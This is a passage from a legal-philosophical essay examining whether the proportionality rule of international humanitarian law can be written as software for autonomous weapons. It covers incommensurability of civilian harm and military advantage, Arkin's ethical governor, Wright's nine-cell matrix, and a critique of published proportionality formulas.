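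These successes depend on where the open terms occur. Most of the British Nationality Act depends on dates, places and parents, and Sergot and colleagues found vague phrases only at the lowest level of detail. A program can therefore do much useful work before someone has to judge Peter's character. In the proportionality rule, the open term, "excessive", is the verdict itself. A program built in the same way would tell the commander that the strike is lawful if the expected harm is not excessive, but the commander would still have to judge whether it is.

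Catala shows both how well software can handle exceptions and where this stops. Its basic expression has a list of exceptions, a condition and a result:

⟨ *e₁*, …, *eₙ* | *condition* : *result* ⟩

If no exception applies, the program returns the result when the condition is true and reports a gap when it is false. If exactly one exception applies, the program returns that exception's value. If two or more apply, it returns a conflict error, indicating that the statute is ambiguous. A programmer could write the entry for the assaulting tank in this form, with the enemy's surrender as an exception, and the program's answer would change when the surrender was announced.

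The remote-controlled tank would produce no error. Because the record shows that the crew has left, the program applies the entry for abandoned tanks and returns "unlawful", although the tank is about to fire. Catala can report that no rule covers a case or that two exceptions conflict, but not that a rule applies in a situation its drafters never imagined. Bench-Capon and Visser noted a version of this problem. Builders of legal software have often restricted it to easy cases, but then someone has to separate the easy cases from the hard ones.

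Heydari and Leowald propose two levels of checking. Where the law leaves no room for interpretation, as with a filing deadline, software can prove that a result follows from the encoded rule. Where the law requires interpretation, software can only check that an argument covers every required step and that the steps connect. The second check could confirm that the staff had estimated the civilian harm, stated the military advantage and considered a smaller bomb. This would help catch careless planning, but two staffs could pass the check and still reach opposite conclusions about the tank.

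### Which attacks a list can settle

Some conditions can be listed in advance. If the attacker, after a proper search, expects no civilian harm of any kind, no harm can be excessive. If the attack offers no military advantage, any expected civilian harm is excessive, and the target was not lawful anyway. Some comparisons can be listed too. If a strike is lawful with 3 expected deaths, the same strike with the same advantage is proportionate with 1. These entries follow from the meaning of the rule, and applying them doesn't require measuring lives and military gains on a common scale.

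They are safe because they are stated in terms of harm and advantage, so someone has already made the difficult estimates. A programmer would prefer conditions that sensors can check, such as the military manuals' examples of a lone sniper in a village or a farmer near an ammunition dump. But one more fact can change the answer even in these clear cases, as Fuller showed with the ban on vehicles. For example, the dump might contain chemical weapons and lie upwind of a town. Conditions stated in the law's own terms are less vulnerable to such facts, but they leave the judgement to whoever fills in the record.

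Bench-Capon and Visser describe software that works within this limit. It uses one set of conditions sufficient for "yes" and another sufficient for "no", and gives no answer when neither is satisfied. Applied to proportionality, it would give no answer for the tank or most other contested strikes. Hart expected this of standards in general. He wrote that there are always clear extremes, such as a fare so high that it holds the public to ransom, but that these are unlikely to arise in practice and real cases fall in between.

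The cases in between also matter more in war than in tax. A tax office that misjudges an unusual claim can send a refund later, but nobody can undo three deaths. Taxpayers may look for gaps in the tax code, but an enemy who knows or guesses the list can create the situations it handles worst, for example by making a working tank look abandoned.

Courts could narrow the middle range by deciding more cases. Heydari and Leowald use an account by the philosopher John Horty to explain how. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because it is fast enough to endanger pedestrians, although people ride it for fun. The court has ranked danger above recreation, so a later court must also count an equally dangerous motor scooter as a vehicle. The ranking does not settle the case of an ambulance, because no court has yet weighed emergencies. Narrowing the range this way requires a steady supply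 of decisions, but international judges have produced very few on proportionality, which was a side issue in both *Galić* and *Gotovina*.

States could also close the gaps by agreement. Hart believed that legal rules always remain open to unforeseen exceptions, but *On the Open Texture of Law* (Schauer, 2011) argues that this is true only of some rules in some legal systems. A state could adopt a fixed list and refuse to add exceptions. The list would then be correct because states had declared it to be. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, thinks that military AI will push the law in this direction, because the software needs precise parameters and the present law gives commanders a wide margin. Hart warned, however, that fixing a rule's meaning beforehand decides future cases "in advance, but also in the dark", including some that states would have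 decided differently had they seen them.

### Judging without a list

Nobody can write a complete list of the conditions for a lawful attack, but that would prevent a machine from judging proportionality only if the machine needed such a list to judge. Human commanders have no complete list either. Hart said that we face new choices because "we are men, not gods", and this limits officers and judges as much as programmers. If a commander can recognise that a remote-controlled tank is still dangerous without a list entry saying so, the lack of an entry does not by itself prove that a machine would fail to recognise it.

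The instructions inside a language model are arithmetic operations on numbers. None of them refers to tanks, surrender or excessive harm, and nobody could work out the conditions for a lawful attack by reading them. So even if a computer only follows instructions, its program need not be the missing list.

*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that words like "reasonable" are especially hard for language models because no reference work covers them in every context and nobody can break them down into well-defined factors. This is a good argument against looking the answer up or dividing the question into small steps. It is a weaker argument against machine judgement in general, since people use "reasonable" without being able to break it down either. Experiments are needed to show how well models do, and researchers have begun to run them.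 *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests language models' targeting decisions against humanitarian law.

A machine that judged well would still not be a formal specification. Even if experienced officers agreed with its answers in both versions of the tank case, an engineer testing it on other attacks would have to ask the officers again or find another measure they accept in place of their judgement.

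## Can military advantage and civilian harm be weighed on one scale?

If military advantage and civilian harm had a common unit, a tester would not have to keep asking officers for verdicts. The software could put a number on stopping the tank, subtract a number for the harm to the three residents, and check whether the result was positive. Many philosophers and lawyers doubt that such a unit exists, and call the two values incommensurable. Even if they are right, officers can still rank many attacks, and a computer can calculate with a range of exchange rates between the two values instead of a single one.

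### Ranking without a unit

The idea of incommensurability comes from Greek geometry. According to the philosopher Ruth Chang's *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013), the Pythagoreans called the side and diagonal of a square incommensurable because no ratio of whole numbers relates their lengths, even though the diagonal is obviously longer. Chang uses "incommensurable" for things that lack a common unit and "incomparable" for things that nobody can rank. In *Hard Choices*, she points out that a lifetime achievement clearly adds more to your well-being than an apple pie, even though no unit measures how much each adds.

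Other writers use the words differently. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable if neither was better and they were not equally good, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* does the same. So a lawyer who says that lives and military gains are incommensurable may mean only that they have no common unit, or that nobody can rank them.

It is hard to believe that the second claim holds for every attack. Few people would dispute the military manuals' verdicts on the farmer near the ammunition dump and the lone sniper in a village, and they can reach those verdicts without a common unit for measuring military advantage and civilian harm.

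Incommensurability is also different from difficulty of measurement. The attacker may not know how many residents are at home or whether the assault is coming, and better intelligence would help with both. But even if the attacker knew for certain that the strike would kill three people and stop the assault, someone would still have to decide whether three deaths were too many.

Vagueness is a separate problem, since a word can be vague even when everything it applies to is measured in the same unit. If an attack caused £1.1 million of damage to civilian property and saved the attacker £1 million in repairs, the harm would exceed the gain by £100,000, but people could still disagree about whether the harm was "excessive".

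### The small-improvement argument

Raz imagined someone who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. Perhaps they are exactly equal, but in that case a slightly improved legal career should beat the musical one, and it doesn't seem to. Chang calls this the small-improvement argument and sets it out in steps:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
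2. A+ is slightly better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good, because if they were, A+ would be better than B as well.

Suppose a careful officer who knows all the facts cannot say whether striking the tank, with 3 expected deaths, is better or worse overall than holding fire. Now suppose a different fuse would cut the expected deaths to 2.9, and the officer still cannot say that the strike is better. Then the two options were not exactly balanced to begin with.

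No scoring function, however complicated, can reproduce all three of the officer's judgements. Suppose a function *f* gives every option a number, and one option is better than another exactly when its number is higher. Neither A nor B is better, so *f*(A) = *f*(B). A+ is better than A, so *f*(A+) > *f*(A), and therefore *f*(A+) > *f*(B). Software using *f* would rank the improved strike above holding fire, which the officer did not accept.

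The officer's judgements might be wrong. Some philosophers reply that one option really is better and we don't know which. John Broome and others think such cases are vague, so that it is neither true nor false that one option is better. Chang thinks the options are often "on a par", which she regards as a fourth way for two things to compare, alongside better, worse and equal. She would say this of Mozart and Michelangelo as creative artists.

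To argue that such things are comparable at all, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is plainly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. She thinks one small difference in quality cannot make a comparison impossible, so she concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too. The same reasoning can be applied to the tank. A strike that would kill 300 residents is plainly worse than holding fire, and if one fewer death never makes the comparison impossible, a strike that would kill 3 can also be compared with holding fire. Several philosophers have objected to this argument, which resembles the old puzzle about a heap of sand, where removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

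A programmer most needs to know whether the options are hard to rank because of ignorance. If so, a better analyst might find the right ranking. If the options are on a par or incomparable, or if it is vague which is better, more analysis will not identify a better one.

### Judges who decide without a unit

Courts have the same problem when they ask whether a law restricts a constitutional right more than its purpose justifies. In *Incommensurability, Proportionality, and Rational Legal Decision-Making*, Veel recalls that the American judge Antonin Scalia compared this kind of balancing to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy.

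Scalia's comparison of a line with a rock describes a different problem. Chang, in *Introduction* (1997), argues that we can only compare things in some respect, as when we say cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming gift. Scalia's line and rock have no respect in common. The proportionality rule requires a comparison but doesn't say in what respect. Someone who thinks the rule exists to save as many lives as possible will compare the tank with the three residents differently from someone who thinks it exists to let armies win while limiting the suffering.

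Timothy Endicott, in *Proportionality and Incommensurability* (2014), accepts that judges often have to decide between interests with no common measure, but denies that this by itself makes their decisions arbitrary. Ríos Carrillo, in *Proportionality, Comparability, and Parity*, argues that constitutional balancing can survive objections based on incommensurability. Chapman, in *Incommensurability, Proportionality, and Defeasibility* (2013), argues that a court can compare the proportion to which a decision satisfies each value without a unit common to both.

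These are good replies to people who think judges should stop balancing. They help a programmer less, because a judge hears both sides, gives reasons and can be overruled on appeal. If a judge's choice is legitimate because of those procedures, a number in a weapon's software does not become legitimate just because judges make similar choices.

### What a computer can still rank

Even without an exchange rate, some attacks are better than others. Let *h*(x) be the expected civilian harm from attack x and *a*(x) its military advantage. Attack x is at least as good as attack y if

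*h*(x) ≤ *h*(y) and *a*(x) ≥ *a*(y).

Without a common scale, an attacker can still compare harm with harm and advantage with advantage. This gives a partial ranking, which orders some pairs of attacks and leaves others unordered. If a smaller bomb is as likely as a larger one to destroy a tank but would kill 1 resident instead of 3, it ranks higher regardless of how much destroying the tank is worth.

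A tester can check whether a system's decisions are consistent without choosing an exchange rate between military advantage and civilian harm. If the system approves a strike expected to kill 5 civilians but refuses the same strike when it is expected to kill 3, it has made a mistake. The tester can search for such pairs automatically. But a system that refused every attack, or approved every attack, would pass this test.

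The partial ranking orders fewer pairs of attacks once we count different kinds of civilian harm separately. For example, one attack might kill one person and another might seriously injure twelve. We could be sure that x is at least as good as y only if x did no worse on each of deaths, injuries, property damage and military advantage. If attacks varied randomly and independently in *k* such quantities, the chance that one of any two attacks was better on all of them would be 2^(1−*k*), which is one half for two quantities and one eighth for four.

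### If commanders would accept between 2 and 20 deaths

A range of exchange rates settles more cases. Suppose reasonable commanders would accept somewhere between 2 and 20 expected deaths to stop the assault. These numbers are invented, like the earlier range of 2 to 10. The table shows what three commanders within the range would conclude.

| Expected deaths | Accepts up to 2 | Accepts up to 5 | Accepts up to 20 | Result |
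|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Clearly not excessive |
| 3 | Excessive | Acceptable | Acceptable | Undecided |
| 8 | Excessive | Excessive | Acceptable | Undecided |
| 25 | Excessive | Excessive | Excessive | Clearly excessive |

The estimate for the tank is 3 civilian deaths, with a range of 1 to 8. Better intelligence might lower the estimate to 1 and settle the case, but if it confirmed 3, the case would stay undecided. Suppose that no reasonable commander would accept more than 1 death to destroy the abandoned tank. Then 3 is clearly excessive, and the software can refuse the strike without knowing anyone's exact limit.

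The range can also help choose between weapons. Suppose a large bomb has a 90% chance of destroying the tank and would kill 3 people, while a small one has a 60% chance and would kill 1. Let *r* be the most deaths a commander would accept to be certain of destroying the tank, and assume that a 60% chance of destroying it is worth 60% as much as certainty. The large bomb then scores 0.9*r* − 3 and the small one 0.6*r* − 1, so the large bomb is better only if *r* is above about 6.7. Commanders in the range would disagree about which bomb to use. But if the small bomb had an 88% chance, the large one would be better only if *r* were above 100, so everyone in the range would choose the small bomb.

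Programmers have to compare the strikes at each exchange rate when they do this. If *r* is between 2 and 20 and the target is certain to be destroyed, a strike that kills 3 people scores between −1 and 17, and one that kills 1 scores between 1 and 19. These intervals overlap, so a program that compared only the intervals could not rank the two strikes, although killing 1 person is better at every rate. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang objects to intervals more generally and offers a proof that they cannot represent options that are on a par.

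Someone must then decide what the software does with undecided cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some theories of choice require the chosen option to be at least as good as every alternative, while others require only that no alternative be better. In an undecided case, the more permissive theories would let the attacker either strike or hold fire, much as the margin test does.

When software is permitted either to strike or to hold fire, switching between the two can increase expected civilian deaths with no added military gain. For example, the software might select a strike at noon, with 3 expected deaths, then switch to holding fire a minute later. By one o'clock another resident has come home, the estimate has risen to 4, and the software strikes. All three choices are permitted. Broome's answer is that choosing one option also means rejecting worse versions of the other,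 so holding fire at 3 expected deaths would rule out striking at 4. A single fixed exchange rate between military advantage and civilian harm would also prevent the problem, which is one attraction of the published formulas that use one.

### Why people dispute the ends of the range

The numbers 2 and 20 are supposed to describe reasonable commanders, but someone has to decide who is reasonable. If an experienced officer would accept 40 deaths, either the range extends to 40 or the officer is unreasonable. Surveying officers wouldn't settle whose answers to exclude.

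The ends also depend on what a soldier's life is worth compared with a civilian's. Bohrer and Osiel (2013), in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels*, describe three positions in a debate that followed Israel's war in Gaza in 2008–2009:

- Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin put a state's own civilians first, then its soldiers, and then foreign civilians outside its control.
- Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer think that foreign civilians should virtually always have priority over the state's own soldiers.
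- David Luban gives soldiers' and civilians' lives equal value, though he thinks that in practice protecting soldiers must usually give way.

Suppose the tank would kill 4 of the attacker's soldiers if it survived. If a soldier's life counts for half a civilian's, the attacker may accept up to 2 civilian deaths to destroy it. The limit is 4 if their lives count equally, and 20 if one soldier counts for five civilians. None of these writers proposes those weights, but moral disagreement about how to weigh lives could produce the whole range from 2 to 20, even among people who agree on every fact about the tank.

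Bohrer and Osiel suggest that each position is right at a different level of military decision-making, from the political leaders who start a war to the small unit fighting in a street. If so, the exchange rate would depend on who was deciding.

There is also no good reason for a sharp limit at either end of the range. If it is arguable whether 20 civilian deaths are excessive, it would be odd for 21 to be clearly excessive. A formal specification needs exact limits anyway, so replacing one exchange rate with a range means defending two numbers instead of one.

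### Counting the advantage in lives

One way to compare military advantage with civilian harm is to count the advantage in lives saved. In *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka (2005) thinks that a nation may kill virtually any number of enemy soldiers to save one of its own, and that it may give its own civilians somewhat more weight than enemy civilians. He favours a rate of roughly one to one between the nation's soldiers and enemy civilians. The nation may be partial to its own citizens, but this is offset by the fact that soldiers have accepted risks that civilians have not.

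At that rate, the strike on the tank is proportionate if it saves 4 soldiers and kills 3 residents. The calculation must count only lives that the strike will save in the future. Hurka notes that in 2001 many people hoped that fewer Afghan civilians would die than the 3,000 Americans killed on September 11. He thinks this was the wrong comparison, because no war could save people who were already dead. Similarly, soldiers the tank has already killed do not add to the advantage of destroying it.

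Hurka's rate shows that people can compare lives on the two sides and give reasons for a rough answer. He does not think such comparisons produce a precise formula, such as 2.7 enemy lives for one of ours, or conditions that anyone could apply mechanically.

The lawyer Elliot Winter (2018), in *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law*, is more optimistic. He regards proportionality as a utilitarian principle that an attack satisfies if it does more good than harm. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, proposed adding up pleasures and pains according to features such as their intensity, duration, certainty and the number of people affected. Winter wants policymakers, lawyers, ethicists and officers to assign values to military gains and civilian harms in a similar way before anyone deploys a weapon. The gain from destroying a tank would then be the friendly lives and property saved.

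Winter assumed that machines would not be able to judge proportionality for decades. That forecast looks doubtful now, but his proposal doesn't depend on it. Setting the values in advance is useful because the people setting them would not be under fire and could give civilian harm more weight than the law requires. Winter also thinks that a state that counts the military advantage of a whole operation should count the operation's long-term harm to civilians.

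Winter's reading of the law is harder to accept. The treaty forbids "excessive" harm, which need not mean any harm greater than the gain. Winter also wants to count all gains, at least by default, but Hurka thinks that some benefits, such as ending a recession, cannot help justify killing. In *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014), Hurka notes that the traditional morality of war can forbid the tactic with the best outcome if it targets civilians. A utilitarian calculation of proportionality could still work within such limits, but a formal specification would have to state them separately.

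Measuring military advantage in lives saved works worst when the advantage is territory. Suppose that destroying the tank would let the attacker take a hill, and that more soldiers would die if the attacker took the hill than if it left the hill alone. The strike saves no lives in this battle, but any officer would say that it offers a military advantage. Holding the hill might shorten the war and save lives later, but counting those lives would require a forecast of the rest of the war, and the law counts only advantages that are "concrete and direct". An invading army can also have military advantages under the proportionality rule, even though it could usually save more of its soldiers by withdrawing.

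Hurka reached a similar limit when he asked how many deaths could be justified to defend a country's sovereignty. The values on the two sides seemed to him "irreducibly diverse", so he had to rely on direct intuition. Intuition gave him definite answers in extreme cases but not in the cases between them.

### Prices on life in medicine and safety

Governments and hospitals routinely make comparisons like these. Winter's example is the value of a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation set at $9.6 million in 2016. If 10,000 people would each pay $960 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $9.6 million to prevent one expected death. Health services use quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year of full health as 1 and a year of poor health as a fraction. A treatment that gives ten patients two extra years each at half quality produces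 10 QALYs.

Chang thinks that if incommensurability is widespread, such models are inaccurate at best. But the underlying choices are ordinary, as one of her examples shows. An emergency doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day might work for 16 and spend some of the remaining time on good meals. Chang doesn't think this doctor has measured the value of life incorrectly.

These practices show that institutions can use a number for life without agreeing on a philosophical theory of its value. They are a weaker guide to how many civilians an army may kill. Health services use QALYs to compare one health benefit with another, and a service with a fixed budget can estimate what other patients lose when it pays for an expensive drug. An army has no comparable way to find out how many civilian lives capturing a hill is worth. The people who pay for safer roads also use them, whereas the residents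 beside the tank gain nothing from the attack and had no say in how their lives were weighed against its military advantage.

Aristotle denied that money could measure every value but, as Chang notes, thought an agreed currency might be good enough for practical purposes. States could agree on a similar convention for war, such as letting an army accept up to 5 expected civilian deaths to take a hill of a certain importance. A computer could apply the limit once someone had classified the hill's importance. But no measurement would show that 5 was more accurate than 4, so the states would have to defend the number as a policy.

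## What do written formulas capture, and what do they leave to judgement?

Roboticists and lawyers have written down ways to compare civilian harm with military advantage, although states have not agreed on an exchange rate between the two. In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin published a design for software that checks a robot's attack before the robot carries it out. The lawyer J. D. Wright proposed a table of nine cells in 2012, and three researchers in the Netherlands published a set of formulas in 2023. All three are built around such a rate, but someone still has to supply it.

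### Arkin's governor

Arkin took the name "ethical governor" from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. His software sits between the part of a robot that proposes an action and the part that carries it out. Its constraints come from the laws of war, the rules of engagement and any other rules for the mission, according to Just Security's *Ronald C. Arkin*, a synopsis of his 2009 book. Arkin and two colleagues built a prototype in a simulator.

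The prototype keeps two lists of constraints, one of prohibitions and one of obligations. A ban on attacking cultural property, for example, is a prohibition that applies if the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. Obligations are orders that require an attack. The robot may fire only if at least one obligation applies and no prohibition does. A computer can check these conditions from recorded data if the robot's sensors identify targets correctly, which Arkin assumed would eventually be possible.

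The software then deals with proportionality in four steps:

1. Take the most effective weapon.
2. Among the firing positions that would destroy the target without breaking a prohibition, find the one that causes the least "carnage".
3. If the carnage is too high given the military necessity of the target, switch to a less effective weapon and search again.
4. If no weapon is left, do not fire.

Most of this is ordinary programming, but deciding what counts as "too high" in step 3 is the whole legal judgement. To run that step, someone has to fill in a matrix that marks each combination of military necessity level and amount of carnage as acceptable or not. The software might calculate that a shot from the north would kill 3 residents and a shot from the east would kill 5. It could then choose north, but without the completed matrix it could not determine whether 3 was too many.

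The search also stops at the first weapon whose expected harm is acceptable. Suppose a large bomb would kill 3 residents, and a small one would destroy the tank just as surely but kill 1. If the software checks the large bomb first and the matrix allows 3 deaths, it chooses that bomb without checking the small one, even though the duty to take precautions requires the small one. A programmer could fix this without an exchange rate by making the software compare every weapon before choosing.

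### Wright's nine cells

Wright's matrix sorts both military advantage and civilian harm into marginal, moderate and substantial, which gives nine combinations. He wanted armed forces to have institutional mechanisms for assessing what counts as excessive, and a small table is easy for a staff to use. The table also needs no common unit for advantage and harm, because it ranks each on its own scale.

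Logic alone can narrow down how such a table is filled in, but it cannot settle every cell. If each of the nine cells must be either "acceptable" or "excessive", there are 2⁹ = 512 ways to complete the table. Most of them are absurd, for example because they accept moderate harm for a marginal advantage but forbid it for a substantial one. If we require that less harm or more advantage never makes an acceptable attack excessive, only 20 ways remain. One of these accepts every attack and another forbids every attack, so anyone who thinks the rule permits some attacks and forbids others has 18 tables to choose from.

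The strictest of the 18 tables allows a strike only when the harm is marginal and the advantage is substantial, while the most permissive forbids one only when the harm is substantial and the advantage is marginal. Both tables are consistent, but if striking the assaulting tank offers a substantial advantage and 3 deaths are moderate harm, the strictest forbids the strike and the most permissive allows it.

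Using the same three words for both harm and advantage can also mislead. Moderate harm for a moderate advantage sounds balanced, but "moderate" only ranks a harm against other harms and an advantage against other advantages. Someone must also decide where each category begins. If moderate harm runs from 3 to 10 deaths, the table gives the same result for 3 deaths as for 10, but may give a different result for 2. The estimate for the tank runs from 1 to 8 deaths, so it falls into two categories.

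### Predicting and scoring the results

Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) make a more detailed attempt in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*. They respond to the common claim that nobody can build rules such as proportionality into AI. Their model follows the steps NATO commanders use to plan an attack, and could run inside a weapon or advise a human.

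The software begins by listing the available options. Each option *d* is a combination of details such as the target, the weapon, the ammunition and the way of delivering it. A filter removes options aimed directly at people or objects that nobody may attack. The software then works through three calculations:

1. It predicts the possible results *r* of each option in the current situation *s*, and the probability Pr(*r* | *s*, *d*) of each result.
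2. It gives each result a score for military advantage, *v*_MA(*r*), and a score for the welfare of civilians, *v*_Civ(*r*). The civilian score falls as harm rises. Zurek and colleagues call the functions that produce these scores Φ.
3. It multiplies each score by the probability of the result and adds up the products, which gives an expected score for each option:

*ev*(*d*) = Σ Pr(*r* | *s*, *d*) × *v*(*r*)

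The same sum reduces a range of possible casualties to one number. If the strike on the tank has a 50% chance of killing 1 resident, a 30% chance of killing 3 and a 20% chance of killing 8, the expected number of deaths is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.

This strike has the same expected value as one that would certainly kill 3 people, although a cautious commander might worry about the 20% chance of killing 8. A follow-up paper, *Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices* (2024), discusses how to combine such uncertainty with the scores.

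The 2023 model also leaves out results whose probability is below a threshold *t*, because the law concerns harm that has a reasonable chance of happening. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the tank's ammunition explodes and brings down the block, killing 100 people. This would add 1 to the expected deaths, but the model leaves it out if *t* is 2%. Whether a risk counts also depends on how programmers divide up the results. With the same threshold, a 4% chance that the building collapses counts if the software treats it as one result, but not if the software splits it into four results of 1% each, with different numbers of dead.

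### The tests in symbols and words

The model then applies five tests to the expected scores. In the table, *d′* is any other available option, *p* is what Zurek and colleagues call the proportionality coefficient, and *g* is a minimum score the commander sets.

| Test | Formula, as published | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | There is no *d′* with *ev*_MA(*d*) = *ev*_MA(*d′*) and *ev*_Civ(*d*) < *ev*_Civ(*d′*) | No option with the same advantage is better for civilians |
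| Proportionality | *ev*_MA(*d*) ≤ *p* × *ev*_Civ(*d*) | The advantage is no greater than *p* times the civilian score |
| Least harm | *ev*_MA(*d*) × *ev*_Civ(*d*) ≥ *ev*_MA(*d′*) × *ev*_Civ(*d′*) for every *d′* | No option has a higher product of the two scores |
| Commander's goals | *ev*(*d*) ≥ *g* for every score | Each score reaches the commander's minimum |
| Treaties | No feature of *d* is on the forbidden list | The attack uses no banned weapon or method |

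An option has to pass all five, and the software ranks the passing options by military advantage. If none passes, it concludes that no attack can meet both the commander's goals and the law.

A computer can check the treaty test against a list of banned weapons, just as it can check the fence around a permitted area. The other legal tests depend on the scores, and their formulas differ from the law in ways that someone reading only the words might miss.

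### "Similar" and "equal"

Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I applies when several targets offer a "similar" military advantage. The 2023 formula applies only when the expected advantages are exactly equal, which is rare when scores are calculated to several decimal places. Suppose destroying a tank beside an apartment block scores 1.00 and would kill 3 people, while destroying an identical tank in an empty field scores 0.99 and would kill nobody. The treaty requires the commander to choose the tank in the field, but both options pass the formula's choice-of-target test because 1.00 does not equal 0.99. The least-harm test would catch this particular mistake, but the choice-of-target test then adds almost nothing.

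The formula in an earlier companion paper is closer to the treaty. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, use the sign ≈, meaning "approximately equal". A programmer would still have to define how close is close enough, and a fixed margin causes trouble when there are more than two targets. Suppose advantages count as similar if they differ by no more than 0.05:

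| Target | Advantage | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 3 |
| B | 0.96 | 2 |
| C | 0.92 | 1 |

B offers an advantage similar to A's and is less harmful, so it rules out A. C rules out B for the same reason, which leaves only C, even though its advantage is not similar to A's. The software could instead restore A as an option once B is ruled out. The treaty does not specify which procedure is right.

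The companion formula has another gap. It selects option *x* if the advantages are similar and *x* causes less harm, and otherwise selects option *y*. Article 57(3) does not prescribe a choice when the advantages are not similar, but the formula still selects *y*, so the result depends on which option the programmer labelled *y*.

### A proportionality test that runs backwards

The published proportionality formula has a more serious problem. Zurek and colleagues define the civilian score as inversely proportional to harm. Suppose it is 1 divided by the number of deaths, so that 3 deaths give a score of 1/3. Suppose also that *p* is 2, and that destroying the tank scores 1 in the assault version and 0.1 in the abandoned version.

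In both versions the right-hand side of the formula is 2 × 1/3, or about 0.67. The strike on the abandoned tank passes because 0.1 is less than 0.67, and the strike on the assaulting tank fails because 1 is more than 0.67. The formula therefore permits the attack that gains almost nothing and forbids the one that gains a great deal, even though each kills three residents.

Reversing the inequality sign would not fix the formula. The test would become *ev*_MA ≥ *p* × *ev*_Civ, and because civilian deaths lower *ev*_Civ, more deaths would make an attack easier to justify. Keeping the original sign but reading *ev*_Civ as harm would cause the same problem.

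The reversal looks like a slip in notation. The text of the 2023 paper describes *p* as the ratio that separates excessive from non-excessive harm, and its least-harm formula correctly favours more advantage and less harm. Kwik and colleagues also give the proportionality test the right way round. With *IH* for incidental harm and *MA* for military advantage, they call an attack legal if

*IH* / *MA* ≤ *p*

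and illegal otherwise. Neither paper offers a reason for reversing this.

A direct translation into the 2023 notation would be *ev*_MA × *ev*_Civ ≥ 1/*p*, but even this can give a different answer from the companion test, because the average of reciprocals is not the reciprocal of the average. For the tank, the expected civilian score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.625. With an advantage of 1 and *p* = 2, the strike passes because the product, 0.625, exceeds 1/2. The same strike fails the companion test because its 3 expected deaths exceed the limit of 2. Reciprocals give most weight to the outcomes in which few people die. They also give no score to an attack that harms nobody, because 1/0 is undefined. Scoring harm directly, as the companion paper does, is safer.

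Testers could have caught the reversal by raising the advantage of an approved attack and checking whether the software then refused it.

### Least harm, or the best bargain?

Both papers translate the duty to minimise civilian harm into a search for the lowest ratio of harm to advantage.

If certain destruction of the tank scores 1, the large bomb from the exchange-rate example (a 90% chance of success and 3 deaths) has a ratio of 3 / 0.9, or about 3.3. The small bomb (a 60% chance and 1 death) has a ratio of about 1.7, so the least-harm test selects it even for commanders whose exchange rate favours the large one. Kwik and colleagues acknowledge that commanders may reject a precaution that sacrifices too much military advantage, but their formula has no term for this.

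The software compares each option with the whole list, so an option that fails one test can still cause another option to fail. Suppose the commander needs at least an 80% chance of success. The small bomb then fails the test of the commander's goals. The large bomb passes that test but fails the least-harm test, because the small bomb is still on the list. The software reports that no lawful attack is possible, although the large bomb might be lawful.

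One repair is to remove unusable options before looking for the least harmful one, but someone would then have to check that the chance of success the commander demanded was justified. Otherwise, the commander could eliminate every safer weapon by demanding a high enough chance.

Each option also includes a target, so the test compares attacks on different objects. Bombing an empty military truck in a desert would harm no civilians, so its ratio would be 0. If that option is on the list, the test rules out attacking the tank, even if destroying the truck would do nothing to stop the assault. Minimising harm makes sense among options that achieve similar results, so a usable formula would have to specify which results are similar.

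### The tank when *p* is 5, and when it is 2

With the proportionality test put right, harm must be no greater than *p* times the advantage:

| Version | Advantage score | Expected deaths | Limit if *p* = 5 | Limit if *p* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 1 | 3 | 5: passes | 2: fails |
| Abandoned | 0.1 | 3 | 0.5: fails | 0.2: fails |

The formula distinguishes the two versions only because someone has scored one tank at 1 and the other at 0.1. For the assaulting tank, the answer changes when *p* reaches 3. A commander who wanted the strike to pass even if it killed 8 people, the top of the estimated range, would need *p* to be at least 8.

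### Who sets *p* and the scores?

Neither paper gives a value for *p*, and one army could not simply copy another's, because *p* means nothing without the scale for military advantage. If one army scores the assaulting tank at 1 and sets *p* at 5, and another scores it at 10 and sets *p* at 0.5, both accept up to 5 deaths. *p* and the advantage score affect the verdict only through their product, which is the number of deaths that someone has decided the target is worth.

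A headquarters might therefore fix *p* and still have little control over which strikes pass. If *p* is 5 and a strike would kill 3 people, it passes whenever the advantage score is 0.6 or more. An officer who knows this and wants to attack only has to enter 0.6. To prevent this, the headquarters would also have to define in advance what deserves a 0.6, and its definitions would not anticipate every case.

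The formula also assumes that the acceptable harm grows in proportion to the advantage. If a target scored at 1 justifies 5 deaths, one scored at 100 justifies 500. Reasonable commanders might want the limit to rise more slowly, or might have no single rate in mind. A programmer could replace the straight line with a curve, but someone would have to justify its shape.

Zurek and colleagues see the "key technical and moral challenge" in the functions Φ, which produce the scores, rather than in the tests that use them. All commanders, they write, would agree that causing 5 civilian deaths is better than causing 10. It is much less clear whether a farmer's death is less grave than a health worker's, or whether destroying a museum full of art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside. Commanders do not normally have to put numbers on such things. They can describe the advantage and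 harm they expected and argue that their decision was reasonable.

The model's designers suggest two ways to obtain the scores. Experts could write a formula based on facts such as the weapon's characteristics and the number of soldiers and civilians nearby, or software could learn from results people have already scored. A commander could also enter the scores during an operation. Zurek and colleagues point out that people influence the outcome in every case, but leave open whether such indirect influence amounts to human control.

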